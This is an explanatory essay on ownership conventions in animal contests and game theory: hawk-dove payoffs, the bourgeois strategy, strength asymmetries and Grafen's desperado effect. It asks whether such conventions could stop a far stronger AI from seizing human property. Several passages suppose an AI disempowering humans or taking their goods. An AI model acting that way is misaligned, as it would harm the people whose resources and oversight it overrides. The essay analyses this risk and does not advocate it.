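# Ownership conventions in contests, and whether they could restrain a stronger AI

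## The question and the basic game

Ownership conventions are rules under which whoever gets to a thing first keeps it and latecomers leave it alone. Human property law contains many such rules, and some animals behave in a similar way. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) describes how the primatologist Hans Kummer showed this with hamadryas baboons, a species in which one male keeps lasting possession of one or several females. Kummer put an unfamiliar male and female together and gave them 15 minutes to form a bond while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, that male avoided a fight and left the female with the first. On a later day Kummer repeated the test with a different female and the two males' roles reversed, and again the male who arrived first kept her.

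The swap makes the experiment informative, because if strength had decided the outcome, the better fighter should have ended up with both females.

Males of the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon* behave similarly on Californian hilltops, where they wait for virgin females. A strange male that meets an occupant usually leaves without much of a contest. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) report an experiment by Gilbert, who gave two males the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark on the other's days. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they had a long, physically damaging fight before one withdrew. Each had been the occupant, so neither had a cue to leave.

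Neither experiment measured how large a gap in strength the rule would survive. In *Of Justice* (1751), the philosopher David Hume considered an extreme case, a rational species living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel its resentment. Hume thought common humanity would oblige people to treat such creatures gently, but that the creatures could own nothing against human wishes: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

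Writers on AI now ask Hume's question with humans in the weak position. In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host describes a future in which AIs do basically all the work and humans live off the land or companies they own. Assadi, who argues that AIs with property of their own would have reason to leave human property alone, accepts this picture. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein think current law creates a much worse situation, a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, although the conflict would badly harm both. Whether the rule that protected Kummer's first arrival could protect those human owners depends on why the second baboon held back.

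### The hawk-dove game

The usual starting point is a model of two individuals contesting one prize. Each can behave in one of two ways. A hawk escalates, and goes on fighting until the other side retreats or until it suffers an injury. A dove only displays, and retreats if the other side escalates. Write V for the value of the prize and D for the cost of an injury. Maynard Smith and Parker then give these payoffs to the individual named on the left:

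| | Opponent escalates | Opponent displays |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalate** | (V − D)/2 | V |
| **Display** | 0 | V/2 |

When two hawks meet, they fight, and because the basic game makes them equally strong, each has an even chance of gaining V or losing D. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the prize and the dove leaves unhurt with nothing. Two doves display briefly, and each wins half the time. For animals, the payoffs are changes in the expected number of offspring. V is the difference between winning this prize and leaving to look for another, so a territory is worth very little if an equally good one next door is vacant.

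Suppose V = 4 and D = 10. A hawk then earns −3 against another hawk and 4 against a dove, while a dove earns 0 against a hawk and 2 against another dove. A population of doves cannot last, because a single hawk among them earns 4 per contest while the doves earn 2. A population of hawks cannot last either, because a single dove among them earns 0 while the hawks earn −3.

Let P be the chance that an opponent escalates. Escalating brings an average of −3P + 4(1 − P) = 4 − 7P, and displaying brings 2(1 − P) = 2 − 2P. The two are equal when 5P = 2, so P = 0.4, or in general P = V/D. Escalating does better when opponents escalate less often than this, so hawks spread, and displaying does better when they escalate more often. The population settles at P = 0.4, either because every individual escalates in 40% of its contests or because 40% of individuals always escalate.

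In this mix, two hawks meet in 16% of contests (0.4 × 0.4), and one of them gets hurt. These injuries reduce the average payoff to 1.2 per contestant, compared with 2 if nobody escalated. The mix exists only while the loss from injury exceeds the value of the prize. With V = 12 and D = 10, a hawk earns more than a dove whatever the opponent does, so everybody fights.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

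Maynard Smith called this sort of resting point an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a way of behaving that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Formally, the common type must do better against itself than any rare mutant does against it. If a mutant does equally well, the common type must do better against that mutant than the mutant does against its own kind.

The 0.4 mix passes on the second part of the test. Hawks and doves both earn 1.2 against it, so a mutant of either kind loses nothing while it is rare. But mutants do worse than the common type when they meet each other. A hawk earns −3 against another hawk, where the common type would earn −1.2, and a dove earns 2 against another dove, where the common type would earn 2.8.

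A strategy that is stable in this sense is stable only against the alternatives the modeller included. When Maynard Smith and the geneticist George Price allowed individuals to react to what an opponent did, they found a stable strategy of displaying but fighting back if attacked. Gale and Eaves then found a second stable outcome in the same game, a mixture of hawks and "bullies". Bullies escalate but run if the opponent escalates in return. Which of the two outcomes a species ends up with depends on how its ancestors behaved.

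The payoffs are also harder to compare for people than for animals. Maynard Smith pointed out that Darwinian fitness puts food and injury on a single scale, but there is no obvious way to do the same for money and death. AI systems pose the same problem because they have no offspring to count, so V and D have to stand for whatever the system is trying to get and to avoid.

Maynard Smith observed that rational players of a related game, in which the more persistent side wins, would toss a coin and let the loser leave at once. Animals cannot toss coins, but a difference that both contestants can recognise may settle the contest instead. If both can tell who arrived first, the rule "escalate if you are the owner, give way if you are the intruder", which biologists call the bourgeois strategy, can replace the wasteful mix.

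### Three ways in which contestants can differ

Maynard Smith and Parker sort the differences between contestants into three kinds.

- **Value of the prize.** The owner of a territory may have explored it, settled its boundaries with the neighbours and built a nest there, and so loses more by leaving than a newcomer loses by going elsewhere.
- **Fighting ability**, which biologists call resource-holding potential. It covers size and weapons, and also circumstances such as a better posture in a struggle between insects. When a strange ram joins a group of Dall sheep, its horn size helps to fix its rank without a clash, and rams fight mainly when they are about equal in size.
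- **Uncorrelated asymmetries.** These affect neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning a fight. The standard illustration is the difference between the discoverer of a resource and a latecomer.

Maynard Smith and Parker gave no example of the last kind, a difference that affects neither value nor strength, because they thought that probably no actual difference is completely without effect on either. Maynard Smith had earlier called the order of arrival completely irrelevant to the outcome of a fight between Kummer's baboons, but with Parker he allowed that the owner might value the female slightly more, having spent effort winning her over. They studied the pure case anyway because, if a wholly arbitrary cue can settle contests, a biologist who sees a peaceful one need not look for a hidden difference in strength or value to explain it.

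Most real contests mix the three. A male dung fly mounted on a female has more to lose than his attacker and also holds the better position, while the attacker may be the larger fly. Maynard Smith and Parker admitted they could not explain how often such males fight or for how long. A contest between a human owner and a much stronger AI would be mixed too. The AI would have far greater fighting ability, while the human's only advantages would be having arrived first and perhaps needing the thing more.

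### Four reasons to leave an owner alone

A stronger party may leave someone else's goods alone because it would lose too much by fighting, because others would punish it, because it needs the same rule for itself, or because it cares about the owner or the rule. A growing gap in strength affects each of these reasons differently.

In the hawk-dove game, the risk of injury deters a challenger from fighting, but it deters less as the challenger's advantage in strength grows. If the stronger side wins an escalated fight with probability x, its expected payoff is xV − (1 − x)D, where V is the value of the prize and D is the harm from losing. With V = 4 and D = 10, this is −3 for equals and rises towards 4 as x approaches 1. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, model a passer-by who can take an owner's food or tool. Once the passer-by has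 taken it, fighting back leaves the owner worse off than yielding, so even between equals the owner's threat to fight isn't credible in a single encounter. Owners can make it credible by earning a reputation for fighting, but that helps only those who can hurt the taker.

Punishment by others can protect an owner who cannot harm the taker. Berger and De Silva mention police and prisons in modern societies, and punishment by the group or ostracism in older ones. This protection depends on the taker's strength relative to the enforcers. A burglar is stronger than most pensioners but much weaker than the state. An AI stronger than the enforcers, or one on which they depended, would not be in the burglar's position.

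In Hume's *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, people respect property because each sees that it is in his interest to leave others in possession of their goods, provided they do the same for him. They don't need to promise this, just as two men can row a boat together without promising each other to pull. This reason can protect even a weak owner, but only if the taker has something that others could take, and if breaking the rule against this owner would put the rule at risk elsewhere. The early models meet the first condition by assumption, since every individual in them is an owner in some contests and an intruder in others. Hume's weak creatures fail the second, because humans can rob them and go on respecting one another's property. The dispute about AI and property centres on whether AIs could exclude humans from the rule in the same way.

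In Hume's case, the only check on the stronger side is its own compassion and kindness. Greater strength does not directly weaken that care, since a parent who could easily take a small child's toys can still care about the child. But nothing in the owner's situation guarantees that the stronger side will care. Hume himself noted that Europeans had thrown off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity" in their treatment of the American Indians.

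The four are hard to tell apart from the outside. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi tries to separate them by asking why the rest of the United States does not seize Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The law forbids it, but the other forty-nine states could change the law, and they could easily win a war. Part of the explanation is that other Americans care about Alaskans. Assadi gives most weight to the loss of trust in everyone's property that would follow a seizure. That is a judgement about something nobody has tried, and a reader could accept the rest of his argument but still think that concern for Alaskans is the main reason.

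An experiment can do somewhat better by removing one possible reason for restraint. Dominant male baboons sometimes leave a lower-ranking male's food alone, and dominant long-tailed macaques do so when the food is in a container that the weaker animal can move, but not when the container is fixed. Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership* that this could be respect, fear of being bitten, or the possessor's chance to escape with the food. They therefore put pairs of chimpanzees or bonobos in separate rooms on either side of an apparatus. Each ape worked to release two pieces of food, and in the key condition one of them could reach all four pieces 45 seconds before its partner could. With no possible fight, the apes took the partner's food as readily as their own. Four-year-old children in a similar set-up respected the partner's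 claim and talked about whose food was whose. So something other than fear of an immediate fight held the children back, though we can't tell from this result whether they expected the same treatment in return, worried about blame or simply cared about the other child.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Models can prove that a rule is stable under stated assumptions, but not that any creature follows it. Field studies show who wins in nature, but the resident may also be the better fighter, which is the issue in a long dispute over the speckled wood butterfly. Controlled experiments can separate residence from strength, though usually with small prizes and modest differences in strength. Applying findings from animals to people also needs care. *The continuing evolution of ownership* (2019) stresses that human goods mostly pass from their first possessor to someone else, through sharing,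 rank or legal title. History provides examples of very large gaps in power, but all four reasons operate at once and there is no control group. Tests on existing AI systems involve the right kind of agent, but these systems do not yet have the strength in question.

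## Models: how an arbitrary cue settles a contest, and how much strength it withstands

Suppose everyone in a population follows the bourgeois rule, and each individual is the owner in half of its contests and the intruder in the other half. An intruder gives way by behaving as a dove, which means it displays and leaves if the owner attacks. With V = 4 and D = 10, the owner keeps a prize worth 4 and the intruder gets nothing, so everyone averages 2 per contest and nobody gets hurt.

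A rare hawk in this population also earns 4 as an owner, because the bourgeois intruder gives way. But when the hawk intrudes, the owner fights back, and the hawk earns (4 − 10)/2 = −3. The same arithmetic gives the payoffs of the other alternatives:

| Behaviour in a bourgeois population | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dove | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Escalate in 40% of contests | 2.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
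| Hawk | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Reverse rule: escalate as intruder, give way as owner | 2 | −3 | −0.5 |

Every alternative earns less than 2, so none can spread. In general, a hawk averages (3V − D)/4 against bourgeois opponents, which is less than the V/2 they earn against each other whenever D is greater than V. If V = 12 and D = 10, the hawk earns 6.5 while a bourgeois player earns 6, and the rule fails even between contestants of equal strength.

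The 40% mix is stable when individuals can only be hawks or doves, but not once they can react to ownership. Every strategy earns 1.2 against the mix, so a few bourgeois individuals are at no disadvantage. When two of them meet, they average 2, while a mixed individual that meets one averages 0.8, so the bourgeois type spreads.

Maynard Smith and Parker found the same thing in contests where the more persistent side wins and no one is injured. If owners will persist until they have lost more than V, the value of the prize, and intruders leave at once, an intruder who tried to outlast an owner would lose more than V.

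How often an individual is the owner also matters little to whether the rule is stable. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* (Yee, 2003) applies the model to human property, with scarce plots of land. Suppose 100 people share 20 plots and everyone tries once to intrude on every plot but their own. An owner defends against 99 people and intrudes on 19 plots. Averaged over the population, a person is the owner in about 17% of contests. With V = 4 and D = 10, someone who respects ownership earns about 0.67 per contest, and a hawk earns about −1.8. Yee shows that the rule is stable for any chance of owning above zero, provided that D exceeds V. The model gives everyone the same chance, an assumption Alan Grafen attacked by considering animals that will never own anything.

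### The opposite rule is just as stable

The same argument works if the intruder wins instead of the owner. If everyone escalates as an intruder and gives way as an owner, each individual again averages 2 and never fights. A rare hawk again earns 0.5, and a rare bourgeois individual earns −0.5. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that a contest with an uncorrelated asymmetry typically has two stable rules, each the reverse of the other.

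When followers of opposite rules meet, they either both escalate or both display, and each averages a payoff of −0.5. If a population contains only these two types, the more common one earns more and takes over. So the simple game explains why some rule about ownership could settle contests, but not why that rule should favour the owner.

### When one side is stronger

Maynard Smith and Parker next considered contestants of different sizes who both know which is larger. The larger wins an escalated fight with probability x, between one half and 1. Suppose the population's rule is that the smaller escalates and the larger gives way.

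A larger contestant that keeps to this rule gets 0. If it attacks instead, it expects the payoff of an escalated fight, xV − (1 − x)D. The rule is stable only if this is less than 0, which means

D/V > x/(1 − x).

The right-hand side is the stronger contestant's odds of winning. If it wins three fights in four, its odds are three to one, and it gives way only if the loss from an injury is more than three times the value of the prize, V. No further condition is needed for the weaker contestant to escalate, because it gains V when its opponent gives way.

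An ownership rule puts the stronger side in this position whenever it is the intruder. With V = 4 and D = 10, a weak owner who will fight is safe from any challenger whose chance of winning is below 10/14, or about 71%. The table shows how fast the requirement grows, and how small the prize must be for the owner to stay safe when D = 10.

| Stronger side's chance of winning (x) | D/V must exceed | Largest safe prize if D = 10 |
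|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.10 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.01 |

At x = 1 the stronger side expects V from fighting, so no value of D can deter it. Hume's weak species, which cannot resist at all, is an example. Hume thought that dealings with such a species could not be called society, because society "supposes a degree of equality".

The last column matters for the AI question because V is what the challenger would gain, not what the owner would lose. A very strong party might leave a house alone because it has no use for one, but this wouldn't protect the owner if that party later wanted the land.

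A rule that favours the stronger side is much easier to sustain. The weaker side gives way as long as D/V is greater than (1 − x)/x, so at x = 0.9 D need only exceed a ninth of V. When D/V is between 1/9 and 9, "the stronger wins" is stable and "the weaker wins" is not. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Grewal, Hall and colleagues, 2018) finds the same pattern with a more general payoff table. Either contestant can be the one that gives way if both would expect a net loss from fighting, but if only one would, that one gives way.

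Grewal and colleagues also drop the 1976 model's assumption that the winner of a fight is unhurt, which may overstate how decisive strength is. In their model the winner is injured too, though they assume that its injury shrinks as its advantage grows. Suppose that this injury lowers the winner's payoff by W. A contestant certain to win then expects V − W, so it holds back if W is greater than V. An owner with no chance of winning could still be safe if it could make W that large, though a much weaker owner might be unable to do so.

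Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding the bullies*, simulated contests in which the higher-ranked side always wins a fight, and varied only the payoff for winning one. Twenty agents met at random as hosts and visitors and learned from their payoffs. An agent got 1 for taking a prize from an opponent that yielded, 0.6 for sharing it and 0.4 for yielding. When winning a fight was worth less than 0.4, agents of every rank followed a convention, which was the ownership rule in about half the runs. At 0.4 the top-ranked agent stopped following it and escalated both as host and as visitor. Near 0.7 the convention disappeared, with the top half of the ranking always escalating and the bottom half always yielding.

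The top agent compares attacking with giving way, as in the 1976 threshold. But between the simulation's two breaking points, most agents kept following the convention even though a few bullies ignored it, which would be hard to predict from a single contest.

### Penalties from outside the fight

Maynard Smith and Parker modelled only the two contestants. Neighbours, police or trading partners may also make a taker pay, and a little arithmetic that is not in their paper adds them to the model. Let F be the expected penalty that outsiders impose on a taker whether or not it wins the fight, meaning the chance that they act multiplied by the loss they then cause. An attack is now worth

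xV − (1 − x)D − F,

and the stronger side does better to hold back if F is greater than xV − (1 − x)D. With V = 4 and D = 10:

| x | Expected gain from the prize | Expected loss from injury | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 4 | none |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 3.96 | 0.1 | 3.86 |
| 0.999 | 3.996 | 0.01 | 3.986 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

At x = 0.6, the risk of injury is enough on its own to cancel the gain from taking the prize. At x = 0.99, the risk of injury supplies only 0.1 of the 3.96 needed, and outsiders must supply the rest. As x approaches 1, the injury term vanishes and restraint depends entirely on F, which must match the whole value of the prize.

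F can stand for anything the taker would lose by taking, including punishment, future trade, the security of its own possessions, or its peace of mind if it cares about the owner. How well F protects the owner depends on whether it shrinks as the taker gets stronger. If outsiders can punish only by overpowering the taker, and they succeed half the time, a penalty of 8 is enough to protect a prize worth 4. If they succeed one time in a hundred, the penalty has to be 400. Refusing to trade doesn't require anyone to win a fight, but a taker that no longer needs the trade loses nothing by the refusal.

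In a second version of their simulation, Foley and colleagues let agents choose whom to visit. The convention now survived among most agents even when winning a fight was worth the maximum of 1, because agents learned to avoid those that always escalated. The share that always escalated peaked at around 20%. The top-ranked agent received almost no visitors, but it still ignored the convention, visiting whomever it liked and escalating every time.

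The results were more hopeful in a third version, in which an agent's rank depended on its accumulated payoffs. Agents that cooperated well became popular and gained power. Then they turned aggressive and lost their power when the others isolated them, so no agent stayed on top in the long run. Isolation worked because the bullies' strength came from their dealings with the others. When ranks were fixed, isolated bullies kept their power. An AI that depended on human customers and suppliers would be closer to the third version, and one that could run its own factories and power plants would be closer to the second.

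### When contestants misjudge each other

In the models so far, both sides have known who was the owner and who was stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker relaxed this assumption in a model with two equally common sizes. A contestant judges whether its opponent is smaller, equal or larger, and is right two times in three. It may mistake an equal opponent for a smaller or larger one, but it never mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one.

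If the larger side is certain to win, the sensible rule is to escalate against an opponent that looks smaller and display to one that looks larger. This rule is stable when the harm from injury is between about a fifth of the prize's value and 18 times its value. Some fights still happen, because two contestants can each think the other is smaller. The paradoxical rule, under which a contestant escalates against an opponent that looks larger, is not stable at any level of harm.

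The paradoxical rule can be stable again if size is a poor guide to who wins. When the larger contestant wins only two fights in three (x = 2/3), the rule is stable for D/V between 2.3 and 18. With perfect knowledge, D/V would only have to exceed 2, so misjudgement raises the minimum slightly and also sets a maximum. Above 18, injuries are so harmful relative to the prize that the chance of meeting an opponent who has made the same mistake is enough to deter escalation.

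The paper contradicts itself on whether a paradoxical rule can exist when contestants can judge the cue accurately. Its summary of the model states that none exists, but its closing discussion lists precise information among the conditions that favour such a rule. The threshold derived above supports the closing discussion, because it assumes perfect information and allows a paradoxical rule.

If contestants can see the cue clearly, it can settle their contests peacefully even when it is a poor predictor of who would win a fight. If they can't see it clearly, they fight more. Gilbert's two butterflies fought when each had reason to act as the owner of the same hilltop.

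But confusion about ownership does not always weaken the bourgeois rule. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues, 2014) models intruders that sometimes believe they are owners, as may happen when the real owner is away for a while. In the models, these mistakes made the rule stable under a wider range of conditions.

Contestants can also learn about strength by fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed a contest of up to five rounds for a prize worth 10, in which losing successive rounds lowers a contestant's payoff by 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16. When the two sides are equal, 28% of individuals give up after losing once and 72% go on until they have lost four rounds. When the stronger side wins each round 70% to 80% of the time, everyone gives up after the third loss. At 85% or 90% they give up after the second loss, and at 95% after the first. As the gap in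 strength grows, contests get shorter and the stronger side loses less in winning them.

In Grewal and colleagues' simulations, imperfect knowledge sometimes helped the weaker side. Two animals began by always fighting and revised their estimates of each other's strength over 200 encounters. The stronger would win 65% of fights, enough for it to gain by fighting if it knew its odds. When injuries did little harm, the stronger came to dominate. When injuries did more harm, both ended up displaying and sharing the resource, even though the stronger would still have gained from fighting. This result depended partly on the assumption that an animal comes to prefer display, whatever its opponent would do, once it expects fighting to leave it worse off.

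Weak contestants may try to create such uncertainty by bluffing. Maynard Smith and Parker modeled features such as manes, which make an animal look bigger without making it stronger. In their model, bluffing spreads as long as opponents can't detect it. An animal that can detect it gains by exposing bluffers, but it also fights true equals whose large manes scare other animals away. If the two situations are equally common, the ability to detect bluffs spreads only when D is less than 2V. So when injuries are serious, bluffing may survive even if it could be detected. The model doesn't cover much stronger opponents, which risk little injury by testing a bluff, because its bluffers look only one size larger than they are.

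### How one rule gets chosen

The simple game permits a rule that the owner wins, a rule that the intruder wins, and rules based on other cues. Biologists want to know why the rule that owners win is so much more common. Berger and De Silva note that because the game is symmetric, it can't give a satisfactory answer unless the modeller adds some real difference between owners and intruders.

A small difference in the prize's value to each side is enough to establish a convention. Suppose that in a population in the 40% mix with D = 10, owners value the prize at 5 and intruders at 3. Against an opponent that escalates 40% of the time, escalating earns (V − 4)/2 more than displaying. That is 0.5 more for the owner and 0.5 less for the intruder, so owners escalate more and intruders less until the population follows the bourgeois rule. Maynard Smith and Parker proved something similar for contests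 of persistence. A rule that favours the side with less to gain can be stable once everyone follows it, but it cannot spread through a population that ignores the difference.

A difference in strength has the same effect. If both sides value the prize at 4 and one of them wins 60% of fights, escalating gives the stronger side 0.56 more than displaying and the weaker side 0.56 less. So where no rule exists yet, the stronger side probably wins. To keep the prize, a weak owner needs the ownership rule to be in place already and the stronger side's advantage to stay under the threshold.

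Yee argues that the intruder rule is rare because moving is a burden. If intruders always won, everyone would keep leaving their homes and taking someone else's, as some social spiders do with their webs. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues doubt that confusion about ownership fully explains why the rule is rare. Foley and colleagues give a reason to doubt that ownership always has the advantage. When their agents could choose whom to visit, most groups settled on hosts yielding to visitors, because agents prefer to visit hosts who let them win.

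People can also choose a rule because it stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without communicating. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Any other place would have worked as well if both had picked it, but each expected the other to think of this one. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point. First possession is a good candidate because only one person can be first, and others can often see who it was. But a large difference in strength is also easy to see, so being conspicuous doesn't by itself favour the owner.

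Hume described something close to this two centuries earlier, in *Of the rules, which determine property*. People who have agreed to leave each other's possessions alone still have to decide who possesses what. Giving each thing to whoever would use it best would restart the quarrels, because people are biased judges of who that is. Hume thought they would quickly agree that everyone should keep what they already had, since people become attached to what they have long used and can easily do without what they never had. But once a society exists, this rule would reward theft, so people turn to first possession, or to long possession where nobody can establish who was first.

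Hume suspected that these rules come more from the imagination than from usefulness. He described a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrelling over a bottle of Rhenish, one of Burgundy and one of port. An umpire who wanted to look impartial would naturally give each man the wine of his own country.

People who agree that the first possessor wins can still fight over what counts as possession, and imagination does not always supply an answer. Hume retells a story of two Greek colonies that each sent a runner to claim a deserted city. The slower runner, seeing that he would lose, threw his spear into the gate before his rival arrived. Hume thought the dispute impossible to decide. He was more confident that someone who has chased a hare to exhaustion would feel wronged if a stranger stepped in and seized it. A New York court took a different view in the fox-hunting case *Pierson v. Post*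 (1805). As Yee describes the ruling, pursuit gives no title to a wild animal, and a hunter must physically control it or mortally wound it.

Rules of this kind can hold without anyone having designed them. Hume thought that the rule of stable possession arose gradually, as people repeatedly suffered from breaking it, and he compared it to languages and to the use of gold and silver as money. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, observes that British drivers who ignore seat-belt laws, or even drive drunk, usually keep to the left. Crawford (2022), writing for lawyers, quotes Sugden's lesson that "a society can be ordered without anyone ordering it". Collins (2013), in *Spontaneous order*, describes the driving example as a game in which two oncoming cars pass safely if both move left or both move right, and neither driver would gain by being the only one to change. In *The Economics of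 Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, Sugden applies this reasoning to property and argues that such conventions can also become moral norms.

The driving example is more useful for understanding how a rule starts than how much pressure it can withstand. A driver has nothing to gain from being alone on the wrong side of the road, but an intruder wants the prize and gives way only because taking it would do the intruder more harm than the prize is worth.

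### Trade with a stronger side

Yee also models trade, and finds that owners who will sell outcompete owners who only defend. Suppose a plot is worth 2 to its owner and 6 to a visitor, and they agree on a price of 4. Each gains 2, whereas a visitor who respected ownership but didn't trade would have left with nothing. If the loss from injury exceeds the average of the two valuations, trading is the only stable pure strategy in the model. If that loss is very small, everyone fights. In between, either trading or fighting can become the norm and then persist.

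Yee uses this model to show that possession and trade can emerge without law. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had argued that a norm needs a second norm to enforce it, which would need a third, and so on. Yee replies that a stable strategy needs no such chain, because those who depart from it do worse anyway. He suggests that law can change the cost of fighting through penalties, and so move a society from one range to another. Yee illustrates his case with butterflies that Gilbert studied, but he cautions that Gilbert never published the study. Gilbert told him that a virus wiped out the population before the work was finished.

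Yee's buyers and sellers are equally likely to win a fight. He does not consider a visitor that is stronger than the owner, but his example is easy to extend. If the visitor wins with probability x and D = 10, its expected payoff from trying to seize the plot is 6x − 10(1 − x), or 16x − 10. If its only alternative is to leave with nothing, it attacks when x is above 0.625. If it can instead buy the plot for 4, it gains 2 from the purchase, so it attacks only when x is above 0.75. Trade therefore makes a weak owner safer, because a stronger visitor gives up the profit from buying if it attacks.

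How far the limit rises depends on the price. The owner will sell for anything above 2, and at a price just over 2 the limit is nearly 0.875. A stronger buyer can demand such a low price because seizing the plot has become a more attractive alternative. Beyond 0.875, the owner would have to sell at a loss to avoid a fight. At x = 1, seizing the plot beats buying it at any price, unless the buyer expects to lose something outside the fight, such as the chance to buy from anyone else.

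## Models: when respect for ownership breaks down

The calculations so far treated V and D as fixed numbers. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that both depend on how everyone else behaves. Where others respect ownership, the winner of a territory can expect to keep it, so winning is worth more. An animal without a territory also has less to lose by fighting there, because its prospects were poor anyway.

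A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a species can breed only on a territory, owners keep their territories for life, and a fight always kills the loser. An owner can expect 10 young. A non-owner that always gives way has a 10% chance of finding a vacant territory, so it can expect 1. The last column describes a population in which territories often change hands, so owners can expect fewer young and non-owners more.

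| | Everyone respects ownership | Territories often change hands |
|---|---|---|
| Young an owner can expect | 10 | 6 |
| Young a non-owner can expect if it retreats | 1 | 5 |
| Young after losing a fight | 0 | 0 |
| V (winning compared with retreating) | 9 | 1 |
| D (retreating compared with losing) | 1 | 5 |
| Young expected from an even fight | 5 | 3 |

In the population that respects ownership, an intruder can expect 1 offspring if it gives way and 5 if it fights, so it fights despite a 50% chance of dying. The bourgeois rule holds only if D is greater than V, and here V is nine times D.

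A difference in strength doesn't restore the rule. An intruder still gives way only if D/V > x/(1 − x), where x is its chance of winning. With D/V at one ninth, that chance must be below 10%, which is also its chance of finding a vacancy. If fights killed only half of the losers, D would fall to 0.5 and the intruder would fight whenever its chance of winning was above about 5%. Grafen concluded that owners in such a population have to fight for their territories, and cannot keep them just by displaying that the intruder would probably lose.

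The bourgeois rule fails in this way when territories last for some time, animals need one to breed, and vacancies are rare. Grafen's argument is strongest when there are no vacancies, because a non-owner then has no future breeding to lose by fighting, and D is zero. Small departures from the three conditions change the result only slightly.

In the last column, fighting brings 3 and waiting brings 5. When territories change hands often, a non-owner's future prospects are good enough that waiting is better than risking a fight. So with these numbers, neither universal respect for ownership nor universal fighting can last. Grafen did not work out what would replace them.

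### Rules that create permanent losers

Grafen used the term "desperado effect" for the intruder's willingness to fight. This effect can undermine any rule that leaves some individuals on the losing side for the rest of their lives. Grafen called a difference between contestants "divisive" if respecting it would leave some individuals in that position.

Adult size is divisive if it is fixed and only the winners of fights breed, because the smallest adult would lose every contest for the rest of its life. The rule that the stronger side wins was easy to sustain when V and D were fixed. But if the smallest adult would win one fight in ten and has a 2% chance of breeding without fighting, it does better to fight, even if losing means certain death.

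Age is not divisive if the older animal wins. Young animals lose to their elders but will win when they are old, so they have a reason not to risk dying in a fight. A rule that favours the young fails because an old animal will never be young again and so has no reason to avoid injury.

A rule that favours owners falls somewhere between one that favours the old and one that favours the large. A non-owner that will probably find a territory later is like a young animal under the age rule, and one that never will is like the smallest adult under the size rule. An AI system that the law barred from owning anything might be in the same position as that smallest adult.

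### What Grafen's argument leaves standing

Ownership can still settle disputes that matter little to the contestants. Male speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight on the floor of a wood. A patch may disappear within two hours, but new ones keep appearing, so holding one brings little lasting benefit and a male without one may soon find one. Some matings probably happen away from the patches too. Maynard Smith had cited male lions as an example of respect for ownership, because they leave a receptive female to the male already with her. Grafen accepted this case because each contest is over only one female, even though access to females is vital to a lion over his lifetime.

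For long-lasting territories, Grafen expected serious fights, which owners would mostly win because they were the better fighters. He also explained why an observer might see respect for ownership where none exists. To find a vacant territory, an animal has to provoke any owner into showing itself, and then leave. An animal that has decided to fight may first test several owners to find the weakest. Each of these visits looks like an intruder giving way, and they far outnumber the one real fight at the end. Grafen therefore distinguished between "respect for ownership and respect for owners".

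He also asked why an intruder would approach an owner if both knew that the intruder would retreat. If all animals followed the bourgeois rule, intruders would approach only by accident or to look for information, so real fights between owners and intruders need some other explanation.

### Feedback between fighting and vacancies

Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, accepted that V and D depend on how the population behaves, but pointed out that desperation alone doesn't make intruders behave differently from owners. An owner that loses its territory becomes a non-owner, so it has just as much at stake. To find out who would fight, they built a model in which the number of vacancies depends on how much fighting there is.

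Each owner in the model produces one offspring per unit of time, and every newborn starts as a floater, an animal without a territory. Floaters take over territories whose owners die. They also inspect occupied territories at a fixed rate, each time either challenging the owner or leaving. If a challenged owner fights back, each animal is equally likely to win, and the loser dies with a fixed probability. The modeller sets that probability, the inspection rate, and the rates at which owners and floaters die from other causes. The number of floaters and their chance of finding a vacancy result from how the animals behave.

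In one of the cases that Kokko and colleagues plot, half of all losers die, both groups die from other causes at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time, and a floater inspects 10 occupied territories per unit of time. Let c be the share of inspections at which floaters challenge. If owners always defend, the number of floaters per territory settles at 0.5/(0.5 + 5c). A floater can breed only by getting a territory, so it does best with whatever gives it the highest chance of getting one before it dies. The model's equations give these chances:

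| What other floaters do | Floaters per territory | Chance if it waits for a vacancy | Chance if it challenges every owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never challenge | 1 | 50% | 65% |
| Challenge at 10% of inspections | 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| Always challenge | 0.09 | 92% | 78% |

If no other floater challenges, a floater gains by challenging. If all the others challenge, fights kill so many that the survivors hardly have to queue, so a floater does better to wait. The population settles at 10% challenging, where challenging and waiting are equally good.

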